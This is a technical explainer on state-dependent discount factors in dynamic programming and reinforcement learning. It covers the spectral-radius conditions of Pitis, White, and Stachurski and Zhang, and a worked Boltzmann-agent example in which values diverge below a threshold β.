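Pitis's Theorem 4 derives the spectral-radius condition from horizon continuity, his axiom that switching policies after step $n$ makes a vanishing difference as $n$ grows. Suppose an agent follows π for $n$ steps and then switches to another policy Ω. Let $u^\pi$ and $u^\Omega$ list the utilities of the two policies, state by state. Applying the generalized Bellman relation $n$ times, once with the switch and once without, and subtracting gives

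$$u^{\pi_n\Omega} - u^\pi = (M^\pi)^n\,(u^\Omega - u^\pi).$$

Horizon continuity implies that the left side goes to zero for every Ω. In the loop, for example, an advantage of 10 for Ω in both states shrinks to 8.4 if the switch comes after two steps and to about 1.7 if it comes after twenty.

The proof needs an extra assumption because the axiom restricts only how $M^\pi$ acts on the differences $u^\Omega - u^\pi$. Suppose there are finitely many states and these differences span the whole space, meaning that we can build any list of numbers, one per state, by scaling and adding them. Then $(M^\pi)^n$ itself must go to zero, so the spectral radius of $M^\pi$ is below 1.

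Pitis instead assumes that the utilities $u^\Omega$ span the space and infers that their differences do too, but this inference can fail. Suppose a task lasts one step, has a factor of 1, and leads to a final state that repeats forever. Two policies are worth 3 and 4 at the start, and the final state is worth 1 under both. The lists (3, 1) and (4, 1) span the plane, but their difference, (1, 0), does not. The task satisfies horizon continuity, yet its spectral radius is 1 because of the final state. The gap matters little here, since no choice depends on the factor in the final state and we can leave that state out of the matrix.

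### The conditions of White and of Stachurski and Zhang

White has a simpler condition because her factors never exceed 1. She assumes finitely many states and a unique long-run distribution over them, which normally means that the policy keeps returning to every state. Total value is then finite if at least one transition that the policy uses has a factor below 1. Each time the agent makes that transition, later rewards lose some of their weight, and no other transition can restore it. Her three-position task, with factors of 1, 1 and 0, meets this condition.

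One discounted transition doesn't guarantee that total value stays finite if other factors exceed 1. In a loop with factors of 1.2 and 0.9, for example, the weights grow by 8% on every round trip. Pitis notes that his theorem directly implies White's result about eigenvalues, although his theorem relies on the spanning assumption and hers does not.

Some economists let the factor exceed 1 for a while for a different reason: to model people who want to save so much that interest rates fall to zero. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) describes models in which people's patience changes with economic conditions. It replaces γ < 1 with a condition called eventual discounting: for some number of periods $n$, the expected product of the next $n$ factors is below 1 whatever the current conditions. Stachurski and Zhang prove that this is equivalent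 to a spectral radius below 1. Eventual discounting ensures that the Bellman equation holds, a best policy exists and the standard algorithms find it.

The order in which the factors arrive matters as well as their average. Suppose the factor is 1.2 in half of all periods and 0.7 in the other half, and every period brings a reward of 1:

| How the factor changes | Spectral radius | Average total value |
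|---|---|---|
| It alternates every period | 0.917 | 12.2 |
| A fair coin decides it each period | 0.95 | 20 |
| It stays the same with probability 0.9 | 1.098 | Infinite |

When the factor is persistent, it can stay at 1.2 for several periods in a row, and these rare runs account for most of the expected product. Total value becomes infinite once the factor's chance of staying the same from one period to the next reaches about 73%. In one of Stachurski and Zhang's calculations, the typical factor is about 0.95, but its swings are so large and long-lasting that the spectral radius is 1.006.

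Models in use can come close to the limit, a spectral radius of 1. Stachurski and Zhang calculate a spectral radius of 0.9996 for a model of interest-rate policy by Hills and colleagues, in which the discount factor regularly exceeds 1. A model by Christiano and colleagues is further below the limit. Its discount factor starts at 1.02, stays there with a probability of at most 0.82 each period, and otherwise drops permanently below 1. The high factor contributes at most 0.82 × 1.02, or about 0.84, to the spectral radius.

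Stachurski and Zhang also prove a general version of the birthday example. In it, the discount factor is a constant $b$ times the ratio of the next period's importance to the current period's. If importance stays positive and bounded, eventual discounting holds exactly when $b$ is below 1, because the changes in importance cancel over time.

In their framework, nothing the agent does affects the discount factor, so a single matrix covers every policy. *Dynamic Programming* adds that the matrix only has to include the part of the state that affects the factor. If a bus company's discounting depends on interest rates but not on its engines' mileage, for example, the matrix can leave out mileage. In Pitis's framework, the agent's actions determine the factors, so each policy has its own matrix, and every matrix has to pass the test.

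### Agents that choose at random

A policy that nobody would recommend can still cause trouble, because many learning agents choose partly at random. In his 2026 paper, Pitis studies agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the value of the action. This is called a Boltzmann policy. The number β is not a discount factor. It measures how strongly the agent favours better actions: near 0 it chooses almost evenly, and when β is large it nearly always takes the best action. The value of a state is then

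$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \sum_a e^{\beta Q(a)}.$$

This is higher than the average of the actions' values because the agent also values having a choice.

His example has one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky one has a reward of −25 and a factor of 2. Always taking the safe action is worth 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, while taking the risky action once and the safe one from then on is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15. The best policy therefore never takes the risky action.

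For the Boltzmann agent, the two actions are worth $10 + 0.5V$ and $-25 + 2V$. If we put these into the formula for $V$ and rearrange, we get

$$e^{\beta(10 - 0.5V)} + e^{\beta(V - 25)} = 1.$$

The two terms are the probabilities of the safe and the risky action. As $V$ rises, the safe term falls and the risky term grows, and their sum is smallest when the risky term is half the safe one. A finite solution exists only if this minimum is at most 1. At the lowest β that allows a solution, the minimum is exactly 1, so the safe term is 2/3 and the risky term is 1/3. The safe term squared times the risky term equals $e^{-5\beta}$ for every $V$, so $e^{-5\beta} = 4/27$ at this β. This gives β = (1/5) ln(27/4), or about 0.382.

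| β | Chance of the risky action | Average factor | Value $V$ | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Almost 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.65 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 0.84 | 21.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.382 (threshold) | 33% | 1.00 | 22.1 | Falls without limit |
| 0.3 | No solution | No solution | No solution | No solution |

(Above the threshold the equation has a second, higher solution, but repeated updates move away from it.)

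With only one state, the spectral radius is the average factor, which reaches 1 at the threshold. Below the threshold, repeated updates do not converge. At β = 0.3, starting from 0, they give 10, 15.0, 17.6, 19.0, 20.0, 20.6 and so on. Once $V$ is well above 25, its excess over 25 roughly doubles with every update. By then the agent takes the risky action almost every time and loses 25 at each step. The weight on those losses also doubles, so the agent's calculated value goes to infinity while its actual expected reward goes to minus infinity.

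### Why horizon continuity excludes the example

The example violates horizon continuity even if nobody chooses at random. Taking the risky action $n$ times and then playing safe forever is worth $25 - 5 \times 2^n$, which is 15, 5, −15, −55 and so on. These values fall without bound, so they cannot approach the utility of taking the risk forever. Only 25 satisfies the Bellman equation for that policy, since 25 = −25 + 2 × 25. That would make endless risk better than always playing safe, although each additional risky step lowers the value. The cake eater, who preferred cake for any finite number of days but bread forever, had a similar problem.

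Pitis proves that if the spectral radius is below 1 for every policy that depends only on the current state, then the Boltzmann agent's equation has exactly one finite solution for every β above 0. The proof has to cover all such policies because a Boltzmann agent gives every action some probability.

### What this means for design

Checking only the best policy can miss a problem. In the example, that policy has an ordinary factor of 0.5 and a value of 20, so nothing looks wrong. In a finite problem, a designer needs to check only the policies that don't randomize, because mixing them can't produce a spectral radius larger than the largest among them. In particular, any action that the agent can keep repeating in a single state must have a factor below 1.

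Keeping β above the threshold is a poor substitute. Pitis points out that multiplying all rewards by a number has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by that number. Halving the rewards in the example therefore doubles the threshold to about 0.764, so an agent with β = 0.5 would no longer have a finite value just because the units of reward changed.

When a problem fails the check, either the stated preferences are wrong or the model is missing something. Suppose the risky action is a business venture, and the agent must spend the next period recovering, with a factor of 0.4. The product of the two factors is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Every policy now passes the check and the value is finite for any β, even though the venture still has a factor of 2. The designer should add the recovery period only if the environment imposes one, because otherwise the calculation converges to the values of a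 different problem.
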